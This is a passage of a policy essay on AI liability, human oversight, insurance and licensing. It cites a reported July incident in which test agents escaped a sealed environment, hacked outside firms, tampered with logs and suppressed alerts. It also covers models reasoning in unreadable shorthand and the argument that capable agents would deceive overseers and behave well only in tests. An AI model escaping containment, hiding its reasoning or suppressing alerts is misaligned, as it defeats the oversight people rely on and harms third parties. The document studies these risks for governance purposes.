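Article 14 assumes that a trained person with the right tools can supervise a high-risk system. American policy on government AI increasingly relies on a similar idea. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the "human in the loop" as quickly becoming the default safeguard in federal and state proposals.

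Green (2021) tested this assumption against research on how people use algorithms. The first version of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 40 policies from around the world, and the version published in 2022 examined 41. Some of the policies forbid decisions by machine alone. Others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be meaningful. Green found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies make everyone feel safer, they help justify the use of faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

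The second flaw resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. If Norwell's personnel officer spends twelve seconds on each applicant and approves a bad ranking, the developer can say that a human made the decision, and Norwell can say that it followed the law by appointing her. The oversight rule may therefore make it easier to blame people like her for decisions they never controlled.

Green studied software that advises officials, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An official who reads such a score at least has time to think before acting on it. AI agents act on their own, often in large numbers. At the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026), Painter warned that agents work so fast and do so much that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Krishnan reports that he said companies rely on AI systems to monitor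 other AI systems instead.

The figures from July support him. According to Liu, Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in all. Suppose one person had tried to read just the 70,000 messages and files that some of them exchanged, at 30 seconds each:

70,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks of 40 hours

That leaves out everything the agents did besides writing to one another, and the reader might not have understood all of their messages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told the same hearing that unreadable communication had already appeared. He said researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in something other than plain English the year before. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to interpret a system's output correctly, which would be hard if the log were in a private shorthand.

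But people could have stopped the attack without reading 70,000 messages. Those who looked into the alert of 27 June already understood enough to halt the test, although they let it continue. Painter's point is about detailed supervision, and a person can sometimes stop a system without following each step, as long as the alarm works and she takes it seriously. The alarm is the weak part, because OpenAI has since disclosed that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts. A person who relies on automated monitoring may therefore get no warning.

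### Treating the duty as a ban

The usual objection to Article 14, which requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, is that people can't provide that oversight. A defender can reply that the duty is meant to make it unlawful to sell a system for a high-risk use if nobody can oversee it effectively. Food law similarly gives no exemption to a manufacturer that can't make a product safe to eat.

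On this reading, developers and deployers would have to change the job until a person could supervise it. Norwell could have its hiring agent rank 60 applicants at a time, or give the officer two days. If a similar duty covered storage agents, Norwell could make its agent ask before deleting more than a hundred files. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* proposes a similar approach for the United States. It would tie safeguards to an agent's powers, such as running code, spending money or logging into other systems, and require human approval for the most serious actions. Regulators can check those permissions more easily than they can judge a model's intelligence.

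Green's own proposal would have much the same effect for governments. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The wording of Article 14 only partly supports such a strict reading. Oversight has to be "effective", but the measures need only match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and developers must build them in only "when technically feasible". A company could argue that a quick look by a tired employee is proportionate. To prove otherwise, regulators could adapt a test from airports, where scanners sometimes insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real luggage to see whether staff notice. A regulator could plant fifty bad decisions among an agent's real ones and count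 how many the overseer catches. If she caught only four, the company would have trouble calling her oversight effective, whatever controls she had.

A ban also has drawbacks, because some systems may be safer without a person in the loop. This is why the test in Britain's driving law is whether the car is safe by itself. Article 14 has no such alternative, so it could keep a reliable system off the market because the system works too fast for anyone to follow. A compromise would be to accept a good safety record in place of oversight, but few AI agents have one that a regulator could trust.

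Article 14 doesn't cover a test like OpenAI's. If it did, the strict reading would have required OpenAI to show in advance that somebody could follow the agents well enough to stop them in time. OpenAI might have had to run a hundred agents at once instead of thousands. It would have learned more slowly what its models could do, but agents that could find only a few others to communicate with might never have organised an attack.

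## Proposals for liability without fault and for compulsory insurance

An AI agent might break into a stranger's servers in a way nobody expected, even if its developer ran no more agents than its staff could follow. If the developer took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, for which people are liable however careful they were. He would also require developers to carry insurance and let courts award damages far above the harm an accident caused, to reflect the risk of a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

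Weil argues that a company that deploys an AI system collects the revenue while strangers bear part of the risk. If the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it will weigh precautions as though its own property were at risk. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says liability's main advantage over regulation is that the government doesn't need to know how to make a system safe. The company has to work that out, and it might decide to wait six months for better tools.

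### Section 20 of the Restatement

The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. So even here the claimant has to show that the danger was foreseeable, though not that the particular accident was.

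Weil thinks the evidence on advanced AI meets this test, but he doesn't expect judges to agree if they simply apply existing law. He concedes that calling any software project abnormally dangerous "would represent a substantial doctrinal innovation".

Developers' admission that they can't rule out serious harm helps a claimant, but being unable to rule out a risk is different from knowing that it is highly significant. The requirement of "physical harm" is a bigger obstacle in the cases discussed so far. Hugging Face lost credentials and data, and Castle Joinery lost files, so section 20 would probably help neither. It would cover a patient's death caused by an agent cutting the power to a hospital.

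The test also assumes that everyone takes reasonable care, but a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon does not. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous products, such as guns, as opposed to the people who use them. An agent that does harm on its own initiative fits section 20 better.

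Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will spread as more developers catch up. A defendant could also cite the institute's commentary, which treats electricity supply as common even where a single company provides it, because the wires reach most homes. The defendant could then point out that chatbots now reach a great many homes too.

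Legislators could avoid all these difficulties by writing their own test. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of these thresholds. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would do more for a victim like Hugging Face. As Weil describes them, they would make the developer liable when its system did something for which a human could be sued, unless a user or intermediary had intended it or been careless about it.

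### Keepers of wild animals

After the July attack, Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* compared frontier developers to people who keep wild animals. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, its keeper is liable because tigers are dangerous. The neighbour doesn't have to show that the cage was weak, that this tiger had attacked anyone before, or that the keeper could have guessed what it would do.

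This directly answers Matthias's argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine whose actions nobody can predict. A tiger's keeper can't predict its actions either, but the law still holds him responsible for choosing to keep it.

Weil uses the July attack to argue that liability should not depend on carelessness. OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules that forbade hacking of this kind and had sealed the test environment, yet the agents got out. But he was writing in the week after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, before its technical report described the warning signs of May and June. Those signs suggest that OpenAI had reason to doubt its safeguards before the attack. An ordinary negligence claim might therefore succeed, which makes the example weaker support for strict liability than it first seemed.

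The comparison also depends on the system. People have long experience with tigers, while each new model is partly unknown, and millions of people use related models every day without injury. An agent instructed to hack with its safety filters off could reasonably count as wild. Norwell's storage agent is more like a dog not known to be dangerous, whose keeper isn't strictly liable. Some American courts have also required proof of negligence in suits against public zoos, which suggests that judges may be more lenient when keeping dangerous animals benefits the public.

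### Damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Strict liability can make a company pay only for accidents it can afford. Weil worries more about harm so great that it would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. He would make developers pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $100 million and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

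$100 million × 1% = $1 million a year

$1 trillion × 0.01% = $100 million a year

Expected harm = $101 million a year

If the company could pay for the accident but not the catastrophe, ordinary damages would cost it about $1 million a year on average, or 1% of the harm it was risking. To make it bear the full amount, a court would have to collect everything when the smaller accident happened:

$101 million ÷ 1% = $10.1 billion

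The victims would need $100 million of this as compensation. The remaining $10 billion would be punitive damages for a catastrophe that never occurred.

Weil would add such a sum for an AI accident only to the extent that the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. An agent's escape from a sealed test might qualify, while a chatbot's bad tax advice would not.

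A jury would have to estimate the 0.01% from conflicting expert testimony. If the true chance were 0.001%, the right total would be $1.1 billion, and if it were 0.1%, $100.1 billion. Weil replies that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. That would be true if companies could pay any amount, but a company worth $20 billion loses $20 billion whether the jury awards $30 billion or $100 billion, so excessive awards can't make up for ones that are too low.

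Current law doesn't allow these punitive damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that they require malice or recklessness and that no court has based them on a disaster that could have harmed other people but didn't happen. He thinks courts could change both rules but that legislation is more likely.

### State Farm v. Campbell

Even legislators would have to work within the constitution. In 1981 Curtis Campbell caused a crash in Utah that killed one driver and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for the policy limit of $50,000 and told him that his assets were safe. When he lost at trial and owed about $186,000, State Farm at first refused to pay more than the limit. Campbell and his wife sued the company, and Utah's supreme court approved $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

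The US Supreme Court overturned the award in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). It declined to set a fixed limit but said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the compensation. In the invented example, the ratio is 100 to 1. With punitive damages of nine times the compensation, the company would pay:

$100 million + $900 million = $1 billion

$1 billion × 1% = $10 million a year

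That is about a tenth of the harm it was risking.

Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Punitive damages can therefore reflect potential harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court said that this must be potential harm to the claimant, and that juries may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people who aren't in the case. Nearly all the victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be outside the case. A legislature might do better to charge for the risk beforehand, through a tax or compulsory insurance, than to rely on a jury afterwards.

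### A developer that cannot pay

The damages Weil proposes are meant to solve a problem that the economist Steven Shavell set out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that amount doesn't make it more careful. Even so, Shavell argued in 2018 that courts are wrong to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes.

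| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer adds the cost of each programme to its own expected loss. The total is $60 million for the basic programme, $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one, so the developer chooses the basic programme. But when everyone's losses are counted, the comprehensive programme is by far the cheapest.

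Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here because a developer that takes enough care pays no damages. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it and save $10 million compared with the basic one. He says negligence would also encourage the comprehensive programme, but by his own numbers that programme costs $200 million, while a developer that did nothing would expect to lose only $100 million. Neither rule gives a company enough reason to be careful when it can cause harm worth forty times its assets.

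### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Insurance can increase the amount of money at stake. If the same developer had to buy $10 billion of cover at a premium that reflected the risk, $15 billion would be at stake, including its own assets. Under strict liability, the advanced programme would then become the cheapest choice, at $125 million compared with $160 million for the basic one. The developer would prefer the comprehensive programme only if more than $37.5 billion were at stake.

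Weil wants the required insurance cover to increase with a system's dangerous capabilities and to start before training. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer to provide cover before the work began, which would help if the developer's own managers did not believe the danger was real. He argues that using a model inside the company should also trigger the requirement, since the July attack came from an internal test.

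The United States has had a similar scheme for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents, and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. Under the present rules, the operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the country's operators each contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what else to do for the victims. In a serious accident, operators must also give up most of their defences, so victims don't need to prove carelessness. Insurers paid out about $71 million over Three Mile Island, and operators have never had to make the shared contributions.

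Henson (2024), in *I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, proposes umbrella insurance for AI similar to the nuclear industry's. Sharing the cost of accidents gives nuclear operators a reason to care about one another's safety, and it might do the same for AI developers. But the nuclear industry can spread the cost over more than 90 reactors. If eight AI developers had to raise $16 billion, each would owe $2 billion, and the total would still cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

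The Act also limits what operators pay, whereas Weil wants developers to bear the full cost of the risk. Congress wanted to get reactors built and make sure that victims received some compensation. A fixed limit makes sense if the public is willing to cover losses above it.

Insurers have so far been wary of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent went wrong, but not thousands of losses at once from one developer's mistake.

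Weil said in 2024 that insurance policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion, slightly less than the damages in the worked example. California and New York also generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so those states would have to change their law before insurers could pay such damages under his plan. If nobody would sell the required cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. Weil would probably accept that for a system that insurers considered too dangerous to cover, but an insurer might also refuse because it had no accident data, and a refusal for that reason would be weak evidence that the system was dangerous.

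### Vladeck's shared liability

Weil's rule requires someone to decide which activities are abnormally dangerous. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, avoided that question in a 2014 proposal for driverless cars. If a car crashed and nobody could establish why, the companies that helped make it would share the victim's losses without proof that any of them was at fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* describes this as essentially an insurance system run by the courts.

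It would help Castle, which may be unable to find out whether the model, the software around it or the connection to the storage account caused the deletion. The suppliers could pay Castle and then argue among themselves. But companies that build a car together can agree in advance by contract how to divide such costs, while an agent may start using a tool mid-task from a supplier its developer has never dealt with. A careful supplier would also have to pay for a careless one whenever the evidence didn't show which of them was at fault.

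*The AI Liability Puzzle* opposes applying strict liability widely, because it would be too harsh on developers and hold back innovation. It proposes guarantee schemes, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, for victims whose lawsuits would be hopeless or too expensive. Castle could get its money without suing anyone. But the scheme would make developers more careful only if it charged riskier developers more, which again requires somebody to measure the risk.

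### Herbosch's case for smaller changes

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks existing law can cope with today's agents. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is so unusual that it needs its own rules. Like manufacturers of other products, developers of agents choose the design, the safeguards and the amount of testing, and they can spread the cost through the price. In the United States, he would adjust only negligence and product liability, a more modest step than the EU's new product rules.

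Herbosch takes one of his adjustments from medical law. If a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a chance of recovery, some courts award a share of the damages equal to that chance. Suppose Castle's files were worth £200,000 and another week of testing would have given a 30% chance of saving them. Castle's claim would normally fail because the files would probably have been lost anyway, but under this rule it would receive £60,000. Herbosch would also treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law already imposes strict liability. On that point he is closer to Weil than his criticism of sweeping reform suggests.

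Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, also wants users to bear responsibility for risks they understand, as when a doctor treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis. That is fair to the developer, but it doesn't help with an attack like the one in July, where there was no user to share the blame and the victim had never agreed to anything.

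Herbosch limits his argument to existing and foreseeable systems and accepts that rapid progress may require more fundamental reform. He published it in 2025, before agents broke into several outside companies during tests without being told to attack them. Few ordinary products attack outsiders without instructions, although better containment might have stopped these agents.

### Innovation and open models

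Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model did but receive only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used an answer to hurt themselves, the developer would make the model refuse far too often, even though most people ask for good reasons. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

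Shavell and Weil both reply that the government should subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model handles this question, and that no government could subsidise each useful answer separately.

The medicine example is persuasive against strict liability for everything a model does, but neither Weil nor the Future of Life Institute proposes that. Ramakrishnan replies that a rule limited to dangerous capabilities would be hard to apply. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that can only find flaws in complicated software is. The institute's bill avoids this problem by basing strict liability on the harm done. But it has the weakness Shavell identified, because it imposes strict liability only for disasters, when the developer is least likely to be able to pay, and the institute's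 summary doesn't list compulsory insurance among the bill's main provisions.

Open models raise a separate difficulty because their developers can't monitor what people do with the published weights or take them back. The institute's bill would make a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if somebody else had modified the model. Few companies would publish a powerful model on those terms. Ramakrishnan points out that this would hurt outside researchers, who use open models to study safety, and defenders, who use them to find flaws before attackers do. Weil could answer that developers should publish harmless models and hold back dangerous ones, but the same model may help both attackers and defenders.

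In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replies to Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas scholar who fears that varying state rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. The institute's bill would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it exempts startups and companies that merely use such models. It would also cancel contract terms that make customers reimburse a frontier developer, so small businesses might be better off.

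Weil also argues that negligence law can't cover the decision to build a dangerous system, because courts ask only which precautions were missing. Ramakrishnan disagrees and quotes Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v Stone* that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". He also cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case which held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. He is right that courts can find it negligent to offer a product at all, though they would probably hesitate more with a technology that millions of people use.

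His own proposal is to strengthen negligence law. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong in a human, either a jury could infer carelessness without further evidence, or the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. He would also let victims recover purely financial losses in such cases. Hugging Face could then base its case on the break-in itself, and OpenAI would have to explain why it carried on after the alert of 27 June. This would give most victims what they need from strict liability. The only exceptions would be those harmed by a developer that had been careful, whom Weil most wants to help.

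### When no court or claimant is left

Nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that destroys the courts. Compensation also does little for harm that money can't repair, such as permanently losing control of AI systems. Weil's punitive damages are meant to make developers pay for such risks while courts still exist.

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that might kill a million people, at odds of 1 in 10,000, or the whole human race, at odds of 1 in 1 million. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh costs and benefits:

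1 in 10,000 × 1 million deaths × $10 million = $1 billion

1 in 1 million × 8 billion deaths × $10 million = $80 billion

Even if a smaller accident were certain to happen, a court would have to award an extra $81 billion in punitive damages. If the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the figure would be $810 billion, which few if any companies could pay. Both figures include only harm to people alive today. For the largest risks, punitive damages would be too large to collect, which is the problem they were supposed to solve.

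The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first. Weil accepts that it would work badly if developers expected few such warnings, or if a system became dangerous faster than a case could go through the courts. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Damages would do little about passive loss of control, in which people gradually come to depend on AI, because there might be no accident to sue over and no single company to blame.

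Heavy damages could even discourage developers from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan warns that they may avoid investigating or disclosing new risks if a claimant could later use the results against them. OpenAI ran its hacking test to find out what its models could do, and the records of that test are now evidence in a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check developers' work beforehand.

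Compulsory insurance takes effect before an accident, so it can restrain a developer even if no lawsuit follows. But an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, and it has no more reason to charge for the risk of extinction than the developer has to account for it, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

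## Proposals to license advanced AI before training or release

Under a licensing rule, a public authority decides whether a project may go ahead before anyone has suffered harm. Insurance and damages can make a dangerous project expensive, but they leave that decision to the developer. Several recent American bills and laws resemble licensing, but most of them also leave the decision to the developer.

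### Scherer's certifying agency

Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) contains the fullest early proposal. Scherer thought courts were good at deciding what caused a particular accident and who should pay for it, but badly placed to control a new technology in advance. A court has to wait until somebody sues, and then it hears mostly about the feature that caused the harm, so it may never learn how the technology performs the rest of the time. Lawyers choose cases that pay, which may not be those that would prevent the most harm, and each side can usually find an expert to support it. Legal standards also develop slowly and can differ from state to state.

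An agency can employ specialists and act earlier. Scherer admitted that its experts might know only the previous generation of AI, and that a federal rule can take so long that the product does its damage first. He also worried that AI projects would be hard to find, because they needed little physical infrastructure and their contributors could be scattered across the world. This is less of a concern for the most advanced models, which take enormous data centres to train. Scherer's concern that outsiders may not be able to detect what is dangerous in a finished system still applies.

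Under Scherer's proposed statute, a developer could apply for a certificate by submitting its source code and test results. The agency would run its own tests and could approve a system for certain settings only. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but everyone who developed, sold or operated one would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, and the victim could collect the whole loss from any of them.

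If Norwell's storage agent had no certificate when it deleted Castle Joinery's records, Castle could recover its full loss from Norwell or the developer without proving that either was careless. If the agent was certified, Castle would again have to argue about what a reasonable company would have foreseen. Certification would therefore remove strict liability where victims most need it, when everybody was careful. Scherer proposes that the agency run a fund for victims of certified systems, but the fund would pay only those who had won in court and found that the companies responsible were insolvent.

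The scheme also relies on developers fearing strict liability, which is a weaker deterrent for a company that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Scherer conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, something closer to drug approval might be necessary, with no sales until the agency approved the product.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

Even drug approval assumes that a regulator can learn what it needs from tests. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, deny this for one class of system. The five co-authors, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published their argument in *Science*. It concerns "long-term planning agents", and runs roughly as follows:

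1. A long-term planning agent chooses whichever plan it expects to serve its goal best over a long period.
2. People who can switch the agent off or change its goal might get in the way of almost any such plan. A sufficiently capable agent therefore has an incentive to deceive them or escape their control if it gets the chance.
3. Tests are unlikely to reveal this. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, while a test that offers a real chance of escape may end in one.

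Cohen and colleagues conclude that "developers should not be permitted to build" such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They would also require developers to report relevant work. The ban would apply before training, regardless of any test results.

The weakest premise is that real agents will have this incentive. An ideal planner with a single goal would have it almost by definition, but whether training produces anything like an ideal planner is an empirical question. The July agents tampered with logs, which is evidence of deception in pursuit of a task, but not of a long-term plan to avoid human control.

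The premise about tests is more persuasive, although it doesn't yet describe every current model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude attacked a real software registry that it had mistaken for a simulated one. A model that makes that mistake can't reliably save its good behaviour for tests, though nobody knows how long this limitation will last.

To enforce a ban, regulators would also have to decide which planned systems were "sufficiently capable" without testing them, which in practice probably means going by the computing power used. Computing power is a crude guide to capability, and a developer could lawfully train a general model, then turn it into a long-term planner at much lower cost.

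### California's SB 1047

No legislature has passed a ban of this kind. California's legislature passed a milder bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to switch the model off completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could contribute to a disaster, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million of damage, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable.

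The developer would have made the judgement on its own evidence, without an official's approval, and the attorney general could have gone to court if the developer broke the rules. The restriction on risky models didn't apply to reasonable evaluation, so OpenAI could probably have run its hacking test, but it would still have needed the safety plan and the off switch.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and could hold back useful innovation.

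A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, so the objection about size can't have been decisive. A more important difference is that SB 53 never forbids a release.

Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the law should regulate the technology itself as well as its particular uses, because some of the gravest risks aren't tied to any one use. July's events support their argument. A hacking test in a sealed environment isn't a high-risk setting in the usual sense, and OpenAI had not chosen Hugging Face as a setting. Newsom's focus on high-risk settings makes more sense for a tool with one job, such as reading X-rays.

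### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill on 29 September 2025, the text of which is in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Anyone developing a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day:

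$1 million × 365 days = $365 million a year

The penalty is serious, but it applies only to developers who refuse to take part, and the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. If the department's experts found that a model lied to its operators and disabled their controls, they would formally report this to the developer, who could still release the model.

The tests would look for "loss-of-control scenarios", which the bill defines broadly to include any case in which a system departs from its operators' rules or acts beyond the scope they intended. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify, but so would Norwell's agent deleting the wrong files. Such a broad definition does little harm in a research programme, where it only affects what is counted. But it would be a poor basis for refusing a licence, because almost every system would fail.

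The department would have to recommend permanent oversight to Congress within 360 days, possibly including licensing. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a personal blog, therefore calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into active regulation. That might happen, although the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse at the end of the present Congress if it hasn't passed.

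### SB 813 and AB 1405

The first version of California's SB 813, from 2025, was closer to Scherer's plan. The attorney general would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models and to withdraw certificates. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. This presumption rewarded certification, but unlike Scherer's plan, the bill would not have imposed strict liability on developers that went without it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the changes to the bill.

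Legislators later removed both the certificates and the presumption. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, one version of the bill would instead have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The commission was later removed from the bill too.

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law states that nobody has to hire one to develop or deploy AI. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive.

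Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors must be independent of the companies they examine, and the state can remove them from the register for breaking the rules.

California will license AI auditors but not AI models. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes the state's two laws as setting the nation's first standards of their kind. The laws may be most useful later, if legislators make audits compulsory and need qualified auditors.

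### The White House's voluntary approach

Federal policy is also voluntary. Newsday (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government has kept the details of the review confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them.

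On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each promises internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of these. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which seems to be a direct response to the July break-ins.

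Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Under the accord, an auditor who found a model dangerous could tell the board committee, but nobody outside the company could stop the work.

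The accord may still have some legal effect. If a signatory announced that outside auditors were checking its controls and never hired any, an attorney general could bring a fraud claim like California's against OpenAI. A promise of "robust" controls would be harder to enforce, since the company could argue that almost any controls were robust. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

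### What developers have asked for, and safety cases

OpenAI has been inconsistent about licensing. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. The following year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from Congress. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, but such rules need not include licensing. For example, a law could require every developer to publish its test results but leave it free to release any system.

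Some developers have also adopted the safety case, a tool that a licensing authority could use. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both written about using safety cases for AI.

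*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, describes the main arguments an AI developer could make that its model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, or that the model wouldn't cause one even if it could. For much more advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that people had good reason to trust.

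In July OpenAI would have needed the argument about controls, because it was testing how well its models could attack. Its case would have depended on the claim that agents couldn't leave the test environment, which was false from late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet. Under a compulsory scheme, OpenAI would have had to stop and write a new case. Without such a scheme, people could treat the sighting as a technical problem for one team.

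Safety cases can also falsely reassure people. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the case was full of errors. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

The proposals differ most in who could say no:

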